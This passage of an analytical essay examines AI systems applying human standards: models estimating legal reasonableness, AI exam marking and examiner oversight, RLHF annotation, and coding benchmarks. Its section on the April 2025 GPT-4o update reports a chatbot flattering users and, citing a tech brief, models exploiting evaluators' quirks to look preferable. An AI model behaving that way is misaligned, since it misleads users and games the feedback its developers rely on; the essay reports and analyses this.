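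On most questions, the models also agreed with each other more than people did. A common measure of spread is the median distance between an answer and the middle answer. The paper compares this measure for 22 questions, and the models' answers were closer together than people's on 13, equally spread on four and further apart on five. For the demonstration permit, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while a typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median. On immigrant detention, the spread was 60 days for models and eight for people. Twenty answers from one model shouldn't count as separate opinions, so a comparison using one answer per model would be fairer. Still, the answers about landlords were nearly unanimous across models from several companies. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a legal standard like a rule.

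Finally, the paper compares the models' answers with those of different demographic groups. It treats the 25 answers as a profile and compares profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same pattern. On average, the models were more similar to white participants (0.702) than to everyone else (0.686), to graduates (0.706) than to non-graduates (0.687), and to people aged 45 or over (0.706) than to younger people (0.691). The gap between men (0.702) and women (0.695) was smaller.

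All four gaps are statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the tests used thousands of artificial profiles, each assembled at random from the answers of roughly 250 people. Drawing more profiles makes any gap look more certain without adding any people. The human groups differed significantly from each other on only three questions, and on one of these, lawyers' fees, every family of models was closer to the graduates. I would treat the demographic result as a reason to survey more people, particularly from groups with few members in the sample.

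### The reading that is easiest to compute

When Sheppard wrote in 2021, Apple's assistant Siri could set an alarm for 8:00 but not for "a reasonable wake-up time". It just asked what time that was. Sheppard argues that people who want to automate a standard that computers can't handle may change the law without a vote. A standard as open as reasonable care has several competing readings, some of which resemble rules. Settling on one reading looks like interpreting the law, whereas replacing a rule looks like changing it, so those who favour automation may choose the reading that is easiest to program.

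Average conduct is the obvious candidate. Given enough data, a program only has to check whether the defendant's figure is above or below the average. Cars already record speed and braking, although nobody has comparable records of how often fairground operators look up from their controls. The Hand formula is also simple arithmetic once someone supplies the three numbers, but putting a value on a human life isn't a problem that more data will solve. Both readings are marginal in American law. Sheppard expected their advantage to shrink as technology improved, so that more widely accepted readings such as convention could find favour again. (Removing jurors would have a democratic cost on any reading.)

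With language models, that forecast has largely come true. A model can judge an accident from an ordinary description, without anyone first reducing reasonable care to a number. In the negligence replication, the models responded to both custom and cost, though no programmer had told them how to combine the two. A court or company that wanted an AI judge would no longer have to adopt a fringe theory to get an answer.

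Someone would still have to check the model's answers, and some readings of reasonableness are much easier to check against than others. Researchers can quickly compare a model's answers with a survey of lay opinion, but they have no comparable way to test whether its answers fit a moral ideal. So the pressure Sheppard describes may now favor the reading that is easiest to test rather than the one that is easiest to program. Arbel hints at this in suggesting that, now that lay judgments are cheap to estimate, some theories of reasonableness look like "second-best adaptations to institutional incapacity". That may be true of some theorists, but the fact that lay opinion is now cheap to measure doesn't mean that it is what makes conduct reasonable. Arbel would use the models only as an aid, much as courts use dictionaries, and would let judges depart from lay opinion if they do so openly.

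Rules can also come back through the answers themselves. Nobody told 26 models to read "reasonable notice" as 24 hours, yet a tenant who asked almost any of them would get that figure. (Whether such uniformity would change the standard over time is a further question.)

### What a match with lay opinion would show

Even if a model matched lay opinion exactly in both direction and size, how useful it was would depend on how reasonable care is interpreted. If reasonable care means average conduct, the judge needs to know what people do, and opinions about what is reasonable are a poor substitute, since Tobia found that they depart from the average. The negligence scenarios also stated how common the precaution was, so a model could do well on them without knowing how often shops actually check their floors.

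If the Hand formula defines reasonableness, an automated judge shouldn't match jurors perfectly. The people in Jaeger's experiments barely distinguished precautions that were worth their cost from precautions that weren't, so a judge that agreed with them would often misapply the formula. Under the formula, the models' stronger response to cost would be an improvement, even though it counts as an error when we compare them with jurors. We could test this without jurors by giving the judge cases in which B, P and L are known.

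Lay opinion matters most if the standard is a community's convention, but it has to be the opinion of that community. Arbel's personas represent the national population, and a model could match national opinion while being wrong about what a fishing town expects of its boat owners. An average of private opinions also isn't always a convention. If half of a town thinks a landlord should give two hours' notice and half thinks two days, a model that answered "one day" would be reporting a convention the town doesn't have.

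If reasonable care is a moral ideal, a model's agreement with people shows what is reasonable only to the extent that people's moral judgment is sound. A model that matched their judgments would also reproduce any prejudice that most of them share. Arbel also warns that models favour majority views and may bring back the old "reasonable man", whose reactions the law treated as everyone's.

A few legal tests come much closer to depending on what people actually think, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. Arbel's leading example is a related 1999 contract case about a Pepsi commercial that jokingly offered a fighter jet for reward points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken it as a real offer, and had to rely on her own sense of how viewers would see it. A simulated audience might have been a useful check. But "no reasonable person" is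 a claim about how many people would believe the offer, and a model can't settle that if it is right about direction but wrong about size.

Whichever theory of reasonableness is right, the law accepts whatever the jury finds within the range where reasonable minds differ. Jurors are ordinary people, but they have heard the evidence and have to argue with each other before they vote. The participants in Patel and colleagues' survey finished in an average of six minutes and 41 seconds, or about 16 seconds per question. If a model matches their answers, that is some evidence that it can match jurors' initial views. To learn whether it can also match their verdicts, researchers would have to give it the full record of a trial, give the same record to several mock juries that deliberate, and compare the results. They would need several juries because two of them may disagree about the same case.

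## What happens to an exam standard when AI does the marking?

Negligence law has no procedure for getting different juries to agree on what counts as reasonable care. Exam boards need a procedure for getting examiners to agree, because many examiners have to apply the same mark scheme within a few weeks each summer. How a marking machine affects the standard depends partly on where in that procedure the board uses it.

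### How examiners produce a mark

Exam boards write new questions for every session and almost never try them out on students beforehand, so a mark scheme is partly a forecast of what students will write. Senior examiners refine it before the main marking begins. Then, in a stage boards call standardisation, the other examiners practise on scripts with agreed marks until they apply the scheme in much the same way.

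How much judgment an examiner needs depends on the answer as well as the question. Suto and Greatorex, whose research Williamson summarises, identified four strategies: matching a short answer against the mark scheme, scanning a longer one for a required point, evaluating the meaning and quality of a passage, and scrutinising it more closely. A strong answer worded like the mark scheme may need only matching, while an unexpected answer to the same question needs evaluation or scrutiny. So a board can't always tell in advance which questions a machine could mark mechanically. Examiners also rely on a sense, gained from teaching and earlier marking, of what work at each level looks like, and no mark scheme fully records it.

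The board can't afford to have every script marked twice, so apart from the hidden pre-marked answers, most marks are checked only if a student asks for a review. One examiner's judgment therefore usually decides the mark, within the limits set by training and monitoring.

### What each kind of machine takes from examiners

Feature-based engines are the easiest to understand. Developers choose measurable features of a text, sometimes more than a thousand, and the engine learns from human-marked scripts how to combine them to predict a mark. Experts can inspect the formula, which always gives identical answers the same mark. Suppose longer essays tend to get higher marks because strong students have more to say. Adding length as a feature will bring the engine's marks closer to the examiners' marks, but the engine will also reward padding, which no examiner intended. Developers can leave length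 out and accept lower agreement with the examiners.

A neural network learns its own features, so its developers no longer choose them and often can't tell which ones it uses. They can train a network from scratch on marked scripts, or they can fine-tune a language model, which means taking a model already trained on general text and training it further on the scripts. Either kind of model can learn the examiners' biases along with their standard. A fine-tuned model may also keep biases from the general text.

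A prompted language model works from the mark scheme, perhaps with a few marked examples, so it gets little from the examiners beyond what they wrote down. How it applies a phrase like "well-structured argument" depends on general training text that the exam board didn't choose and usually can't inspect.

Boards have a practical reason to prefer prompted models, since a new question has no marked answers to train on. Some short-answer systems avoid this problem by having examiners mark part of the batch. When a new answer means the same as one an examiner has already marked, the system gives it the same mark. The system only matches answers by meaning, so examiners still decide what each kind of answer is worth.

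### Why agreement with examiners isn't enough

Williamson's working paper sets out the argument an exam board would have to make before relying on a model for marking, though it doesn't test any models. The board would have to argue that the model's marks reflect the knowledge and skills the exam is meant to assess, which assessment researchers call the construct. Agreement with examiners supports that argument only if the examiners' own marks are valid, and even then it isn't enough on its own.

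One reason is that a machine can match examiners' marks by rewarding something else, such as long words. That match may not last once students know a machine is marking and start using more long words. A test on old scripts wouldn't reveal this, because those students wrote for a human reader. Lottridge and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, found that marking engines built on BERT, an early language model, gave undeservedly high marks to essays with shuffled words and to nonsense in complex language. Current models may be much harder to fool, but an exam board would have to test that.

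Disagreements also need separate study, because overall agreement can be high even when one group of students loses marks. Two examiners usually differ because of some quirk of one or the other, but a machine may differ from examiners in the same direction for a whole group. Williamson reports work by Johnson and Zhang in which GPT-4o predicted the ethnicity of essay writers better than it predicted their marks, and its marking differed between the predicted groups.

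A board would therefore need expert analysis of what the machine gives marks for, and agreement figures for each type of question and each group of students. It would also need to compare the marks with other measures of the same students, repeat the marking to see whether the results change, and study how teachers and pupils respond. These demands are heavier if the machine's mark counts by itself than if it only checks an examiner's. Ofqual's rules also require a mark to take account of all the admissible evidence. That sounds trivial for a person, but a board would need further tests to rule out that a model had ignored the second half of an essay.

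Schneider and colleagues, also cited in the working paper, recommend checking an automated marker on the questions in each new exam, because a marker that did well on other questions may not do well on these. Examiners would then still have to mark a sample of the new scripts, which would use up part of the saving.

Zerilli and colleagues think critics hold machines to a double standard, since nobody can inspect an examiner's brain either. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replies that we don't rely on an individual's reasoning alone, because institutions add checks that compensate for individual weaknesses. That reply is only partly convincing, because some of those checks could work on machines too. A board could slip pre-marked answers into a machine's queue and let students challenge its marks. But retraining is harder to carry over to machines. Senior examiners can discuss a disputed mark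 with a colleague and expect her to apply the lesson to other essays, whereas adjusting a model can have unintended effects. When Tate and colleagues turned down the setting that controls randomness, some models' marks became more variable.

### Current models on real scripts

The most favourable recent evidence comes from GCSE practice exams. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 student answers to 328 questions, about 15% of them with handwritten input. Two qualified examiners independently marked each answer. The models received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction, and ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

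The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A four-mark difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-mark difference.

| Subject | Agreement between the two examiners | Best model's average agreement with each examiner |
|---|---:|---:|
| English Language | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 |

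The best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. As with the judge that always picks the majority answer, this doesn't make them better markers. If the examiners' differences are purely random and their agreement is r, a marker that gave every answer the average of what all examiners would give would have an agreement with each examiner of

$$\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

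For English, that is about 0.79. A score of 0.75 suggests that a model marks fairly close to the average examiner, which is impressive for essays and roughly meets the standard of correctness in the community account. But the English result is based on only eight questions and 899 answers. The researchers also work for Medly AI, which wrote the practice exams, and official papers may differ.

University essays gave much weaker results. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. For each model, they tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, then tested the one with the smallest errors on the rest. The best weighted kappa was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model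 was best at every university, and combining the three models didn't reliably help because they tended to make the same error.

That error was to pull marks towards the middle, so that weak assignments got too much and strong ones too little. Weighted kappa can be high in spite of this. Suppose half of a class deserves 40 and the other half 80, and a machine gives them 50 and 70. Every mark is ten points out, so the average squared difference is 100. If we paired the two sets of marks at random, it would be 500. The weighted kappa is therefore

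$$1 - \frac{100}{500} = 0.8,$$

which researchers usually regard as close agreement, even though the machine has halved the gap between the strong and weak students.

We should expect some pull towards the middle. When a marker is unsure, guessing near the average keeps the squared error down, and Corsi and colleagues chose their prompts by squared error. A second human marker would also tend to give less extreme marks to the essays that the first marked highest or lowest, because some of those marks are partly luck. But a university that adopted such a machine would probably award fewer firsts and fails, without anyone having decided that it should.

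None of the three winning prompts included the university's full marking criteria. Claude and Gemini did best with no criteria, and GPT did best with a condensed version. All three prompts stated how often the university awarded each grade. The differences between prompts may have been small, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a machine can learn which standard to apply from a written mark scheme.

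Machine marks were also more strongly related than human marks to measurable features of the writing. This might mean the models reward style over substance, which is the failure Williamson warns about. It might also mean human marks contain more random variation, which weakens their relation to any other measure.

The two studies don't contradict each other. GCSE examiners work from detailed national mark schemes, which the models received in full. The university assignments also had only one official mark each, so part of the low agreement at Manchester Metropolitan could come from inconsistent human marking. Corsi and colleagues had to take their human benchmark from older studies, in which correlations between markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's correlation at Cambridge, 0.67, falls within that range. Together, the results support Williamson's conclusion that a board needs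 evidence about its own exam rather than someone else's.

### The case from human inconsistency

Human marking also harms some pupils. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported research suggesting that many thousands of pupils could have passed if senior examiners had graded them. Inconsistent marking presumably also passes some pupils whom senior examiners would have failed, though those pupils have no reason to complain.

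The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include exam boards and technology providers, bases its case on this kind of inconsistency in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. It points out that boards use double marking, moderation and statistical monitoring because examiners get tired, differ from one another and change how they mark over time. It concludes that we should ask whether marking is more accurate, consistent and fair with AI than without it, rather than whether AI is perfect.

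That is the right comparison, but the association offers little evidence for its answer. It cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and people marked the cases in which the AI had low confidence. It doesn't say whether the 91% includes those cases or what kinds of questions were marked. For one-word answers, 91% would be poor. Sending doubtful cases to people works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy, and Corsi and colleagues found their models' self-reported confidence uninformative.

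The association was replying to an update of 16 July 2026 to the policy that Ofqual (2024) had set out two years earlier. In the new version, Ofqual promises to enable "safe AI driven innovation" while continuing to manage the risks. According to the notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, the regulatory approach "remains the same", so a board still can't use AI as the sole marker. The two sides are closer than the association's call to "move from policy to practice" implies, since both want people to oversee the AI, and Williamson also sees promise in using AI to check marking and train markers. The difficulty is in arranging the work so that people actually oversee the AI.

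### Who sees the mark first

In the most obvious arrangement, the machine marks and an examiner checks. If she checks every mark properly, the board saves little. If she checks a sample and finds a bad mark, the board has to decide what to do about the scripts she didn't see. Seeing the machine's mark also pulls her own judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*), tested how well 1,339 teachers in Greece correct a mark that is plainly wrong. Each teacher saw one student exercise, a list showing which of its five parts were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed this mark to a colleague or to an AI system. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers then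 gave their own mark.

In the harsh version, the teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points away when it was labelled as an AI's, a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the researchers estimate a difference of 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient version the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh version.

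The label's effect is small compared with the error that remained under both labels. The suggested mark was off by three points, and the teachers' marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, even though they could work out the answer from the list. Some of this error is probably due to anchoring, but every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how well they would have marked without one.

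Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect in the harsh version to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. This explanation is shaky because teachers in both versions rated the colleague's ability higher than the AI's, and gave these ratings only after marking. The effect also seemed concentrated among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but some of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

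Real checking would be harder in some ways. Examiners don't get a list of which parts are right, and after hundreds of sound marks they may stop looking for a bad one. But they would have training and a professional stake in the result, which a short survey doesn't provide. A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, is designed to come closer to ordinary marking. Each teacher marks a real handwritten script, and only two-thirds have an AI assistant, so the trial includes a comparison with unassisted marking, which the Greek experiment lacked.

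A board can avoid anchoring by having the examiner and the machine mark separately. It might average their marks when they are close and call in a second examiner when they are far apart. This takes at least as much examiner time as ordinary marking, and averaging gives the machine's standard half the weight. If an examiner gives an essay 80 and a machine that pulls marks towards the middle gives it 70, the student gets 75, unless the board treats ten marks as a large gap and calls in a second examiner. Errors that the examiner and the machine share will also pass unnoticed.

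In the third arrangement, the AI checks the examiner. Its mark never counts towards the result and is used only to pick out scripts for a second look, or examiners for more training. Humans still award every mark that counts, but the check can shift those marks. Suppose half of all examiners would give an essay 14 and the other half 17, both marks are defensible, and the machine gives 14. If the first examiner's mark differs from the machine's by three or more, a second examiner re-marks the essay and the board uses the second mark. Every 17 then gets re-marked, and half of them become 14s, but no 14 is re-marked. The essay's chance of getting a 17 falls from 50% to 25%, even though no examiner has seen the machine's mark.

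The board can prevent this by treating the second look like a student's request for a review, and changing the first mark only if it is indefensible. The board needs to take similar care with retraining. If it retrains examiners whenever they differ from the machine, those who would have given 17 may learn to give 14, and the machine will then have no differences to flag.

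## What standard do human preferences set when they train and grade AI?

In an exam, the exam board's mark scheme and senior examiners set the standard. Chatbot annotators often have nothing as detailed as a mark scheme, so much of the standard has to come from thousands of their choices between replies.

### From choices to scores

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that can already write fluently, but that reproduces the harmful patterns in its training text along with the useful ones. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the method into four steps. Annotators compare possible replies. If several of them have judged the same replies, the developers combine their judgments, for example by majority vote. The developers then train a reward model on the results, which learns to give any reply a score.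 Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring replies. The annotators see only a small sample of replies, and the reward model, which is itself an AI judge, scores the rest. (A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the same choices without a separate reward model.)

To get scores out of choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

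$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Training runs this reasoning backwards. If 73 out of 100 annotators chose A, the reward model fits their choices best when it puts A about one point above B.

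The model assumes that each reply has a single hidden quality and that people's choices differ only by chance. As with forced-choice ratings, a 50/50 split could come from rating indeterminacy or from two firmly opposed groups, such as people who want short replies and people who want detail. The best-fitting scores are the same in both cases. But if the cause is indeterminacy, either reply will do, while if the groups are opposed, the chatbot should probably find out which kind of reply the user wants.

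Some patterns of opinion don't fit any set of scores. If three equal groups of annotators rank three replies as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

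The last step can remove disagreement that the reward model has recorded correctly. Developers train the chatbot to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If λ is the weight of the penalty, and the starting model was equally likely to give either of two replies, then the ideal result of training is a chatbot that gives A with probability

$$\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\lambda}\right).$$

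If 60% of annotators prefer A, the gap in scores is about 0.41. With λ at 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time and the reply that 40% of annotators preferred only 2% of the time.

### How much annotators decide

Even annotators with a list of principles have to decide a good deal for themselves. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it with the discretion of judges. Like judges, annotators have to apply broad principles to unforeseen cases and weigh principles that conflict. In one of the paper's examples, "take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply, but "see a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts.

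The differences between annotators and courts are at least as important as the similarities. Courts usually explain their decisions, and precedents develop slowly enough for other courts to correct them. Annotators make many small choices that nobody reviews this way, and the chatbot repeats the resulting priorities in millions of conversations. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out that preference data records people's decisions without their reasons.

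Buyl and colleagues therefore tried to infer the annotators' priorities from their choices. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from Collective Constitutional AI and asked GPT-4o which of two replies better followed each one. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours one reply and none favours the other, conflict if principles favour different replies, and indifference if no principle favours either. Indifference leaves annotators with something like Dworkin's strong discretion, since none of the listed principles bears on the choice.

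From this, the researchers calculated several measures:

- *Arbitrariness* is how often an annotator goes against a consensus.
- *Supremacy* is how often one principle wins when it conflicts with another. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict on 100 pairs and the annotator sides with "avoid harm" on 70 of them, its supremacy over "be helpful" is 70%.
- *Priority* turns these results into a ranking, using the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of replies.
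- *Discrepancy* is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 0%, reversed rankings give 100%, and unrelated rankings would give about 50%.

They applied the measures to two public datasets of human choices: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH in the table) and PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU). Principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. The table shows arbitrariness and the discrepancy between each annotator's priorities and people's.

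| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People, general preference | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
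| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

On HH, people went against the consensus more than a quarter of the time, but "arbitrary" may be the wrong word for those choices. Anthropic had let its annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so they weren't trying to follow these 21 principles. A consensus can also consist of one principle, with the other 20 favoring neither reply. Someone who preferred the other reply because it was funnier or more accurate would count as arbitrary if GPT-4o judged that none of the principles supported that choice. People also usually had to choose one reply, while the language models could decline, and the measure leaves out the pairs on which the models declined. Some of the human "arbitrariness" may therefore come from close calls.

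In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) would rather describe these choices as misreading or ignoring the principles. That description fits the HH annotators no better, since they had no written principles to misread.

GPT-4o's own figures are so low because it was being compared with itself. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that applying even one principle can require discretion. For example, one HH user asked whether government officials have to follow the same traffic rules as everyone else. GPT-4o rated the longer of two replies more helpful, but rated the other, a brief "yes, I think so" with advice to check specific laws, more supportive of democracy. A different judge might easily have thought democracy irrelevant. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* notes that language models can interpret the same principle differently, so a different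 oracle might have found a different consensus.

The results for RLHF are more puzzling. The two reward models in the table learned people's priorities fairly well, but the chatbots trained on their scores didn't move closer to those priorities. On HH, Llama's discrepancy was 69.0% before RLHF and 71.2% after it, and Mistral's went from 39.1% to 43.9%. These changes are small enough to be due to chance. One possible explanation is that RLHF teaches a model to write replies, whereas the researchers asked it to compare two existing ones. A chatbot might learn to write what people prefer without getting better at choosing between other replies.

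Razeghi notes that audits using fixed pairs can miss how a chatbot applies its principles when it asks a clarifying question or refuses to answer. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's replies in use are clarifying questions, and the audit contains none. Even if the audit gives the right failure rate for every other kind of reply, the overall failure rate is still uncertain by up to 30 percentage points.

Buyl and colleagues conclude that even the large commercial models mirror human discretion poorly. For PKU, that seems too harsh. The dataset also records which reply people found more helpful and which they found safer. The priorities behind the helpfulness choices differed from those behind the general preferences by 25.6%, and those behind the safety choices differed by 32.1%. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek were all at least as close to people's general preferences as that. Asking people a slightly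 different question changed the apparent standard about as much as replacing them with a language model. (All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.)

### Whose preferences?

Paid annotators supplied the human choices in these experiments, but a developer could instead ask its users, experts in the subject, or the employees who wrote its principles. Coyne argues that whom the developer asks should depend on which of three roles the annotators have. They may *extend* the developer's judgment to cases that its staff have no time to consider. They may provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a wider community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, in which case the developer should follow their decision because of who they are, much as citizens accept a legislature's decision even when they think it is mistaken.

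OpenAI's researchers openly described the first role in their 2022 account of training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. An annotator in that role who disagrees with the researchers is wrong. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them for agreement, which Coyne reads as the evidence role. Two reward models can therefore both be said to have learned "human preferences" even if one mainly learned what OpenAI's researchers wanted and the other what a group of crowdworkers thought.

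The role also determines which checks make sense. Testing annotators against the developer's answers is sensible if they are supposed to extend its judgment, but if they are supposed to represent the public, it screens out people whose different views the developer needs to hear. Instructions often leave the role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but one annotator could judge that by company policy, another by her own opinion, and a third by what most people would say. Coyne suspects that this ambiguity partly explains why annotators often agree so little.

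Different communities can also have good reasons to disagree about the same reply. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A blunt reply says to see a doctor immediately and mentions depression, diabetes and even a brain tumour. A cheerful reply also recommends a doctor, but adds that the user will quickly feel better. Suppose 80% of users prefer the cheerful reply and 80% of doctors prefer the blunt one, because it is less likely to let someone put off an appointment. (These percentages are invented.) The reward model's scores then depend on who made the comparisons:

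| Who compares the replies | Share preferring the cheerful reply | Cheerful reply's score minus blunt reply's |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users only | 80% | +1.39 |
| Nine users for every doctor | 74% | +1.05 |
| Equal numbers of each | 50% | 0 |
| Doctors only | 20% | −1.39 |

With equal numbers of users and doctors, the reward model scores the replies as tied, although most people in each group have a clear preference. The cheerful reply may be more helpful to an anxious user who needs sleep, and the blunt one to a user with untreated diabetes. An employee whose only principle is to refer users to experts could approve of both.

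### Users liked the flattering version

In April 2025, user approval conflicted with OpenAI's own standard for its model. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

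OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct and safe, whether it follows the company's published principles (the Model Spec) and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

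A small increase in the weight given to user feedback can be enough for training to start pushing a chatbot towards flattery. In an invented example, a flattering reply scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal, which has a fixed weight of 1, and two points higher on user feedback. If user feedback has a weight of 0.4, the frank reply scores 0.2 points higher overall. If that weight rises to 0.6, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher.

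Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong. The company said it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly, and noted that its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

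So OpenAI treated approval as evidence, and later decided that it had misread that evidence. But in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On that explanation, users' preferences could still be the standard, and the mistake was to consult them too early. A user may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant and feel differently after losing money on it.

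The two explanations agree about this update, because OpenAI thought it failed both standards. They would differ over a flattering chatbot that users still liked after a year, even though they knew exactly what it was doing. Long-term satisfaction would favour keeping it, but the Model Spec would still count against it. The episode can't show which standard OpenAI would follow in that case, partly because users' reactions after the update's release were part of why OpenAI withdrew it.

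### Would the maintainer merge it?

In software projects, it's easier to say whose judgment counts. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge, or accept into the project's code, and their decision is official, much like an awarded mark. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI systems can write changes that a maintainer would merge. Maintainers write down what they would require, and an automated system applies those requirements, so maintainers don't read each attempt.

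Version 2.0 largely keeps the grading method that *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described in June. More than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects, each spending over 40 hours per task. They wrote the grading criteria and decided which were "blockers", meaning that failing them would stop a merge. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it earns points for the criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

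Much of the grading is mechanical. The system runs the project's tests and checks that the AI hasn't changed files it had no reason to touch. It also runs the AI's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there don't detect the fault. A good solution might fail one of the maintainer's tests only because it gives a function a different name, so a language model can adapt the test to fit. For qualities such as readability, a language model scores the change against the maintainer's written criterion.

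In one task, the AI had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines separately. The user would see the right text, but the attempt failed a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. That risk exists whatever the maintainer thinks of it, but the maintainer decides whether it is serious enough to block a merge.

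The automated grader can replace the maintainer only to the extent that its criteria capture the maintainer's judgment. To look for gaps, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then tries to write a good solution that fails. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out. These checks would miss objections that the maintainer would think of only after seeing an unexpected attempt. A more direct test would be to have maintainers review a sample of AI-written changes without seeing the grades, then compare the changes they would merge with the ones the grader passes.

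Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which covers requirements that a careful programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, the AI should fix both. When Cognition launched the new version, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Since failed attempts score zero and no attempt can score more than 100%, it must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The tasks also became larger, so the drop in score doesn't measure how far the standard rose.

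In 80% of FrontierCode's tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle flaws. An AI agent also found a security vulnerability in one project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. On the actual-verdict account, the project's own change was mergeable because someone merged it. FrontierCode is closer to the ideal-reflection account, since it requires work that maintainers would accept after many hours of thought and several rounds of review. An AI system could therefore fail the test with work that a busy maintainer would have merged.

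### Are preferences the standard or evidence of it?

If preferences constitute helpfulness, one reply is more helpful than another because people prefer it. This view is plausible for length and tone. Someone who likes short replies isn't making a mistake, and no expert could show that long ones are better for them. The view also explains why a developer would ask ordinary users rather than a few specialists.

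It is hard to explain on this view what was wrong with the flattering chatbot. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting evaluators' quirks "to look preferable, rather than actually improving the responses". If being better just means being preferred, a chatbot that looks preferable *has* improved. A defender can answer that only informed preferences count, and that users who knew the chatbot praised everyone's business plan would stop giving it a thumbs-up.

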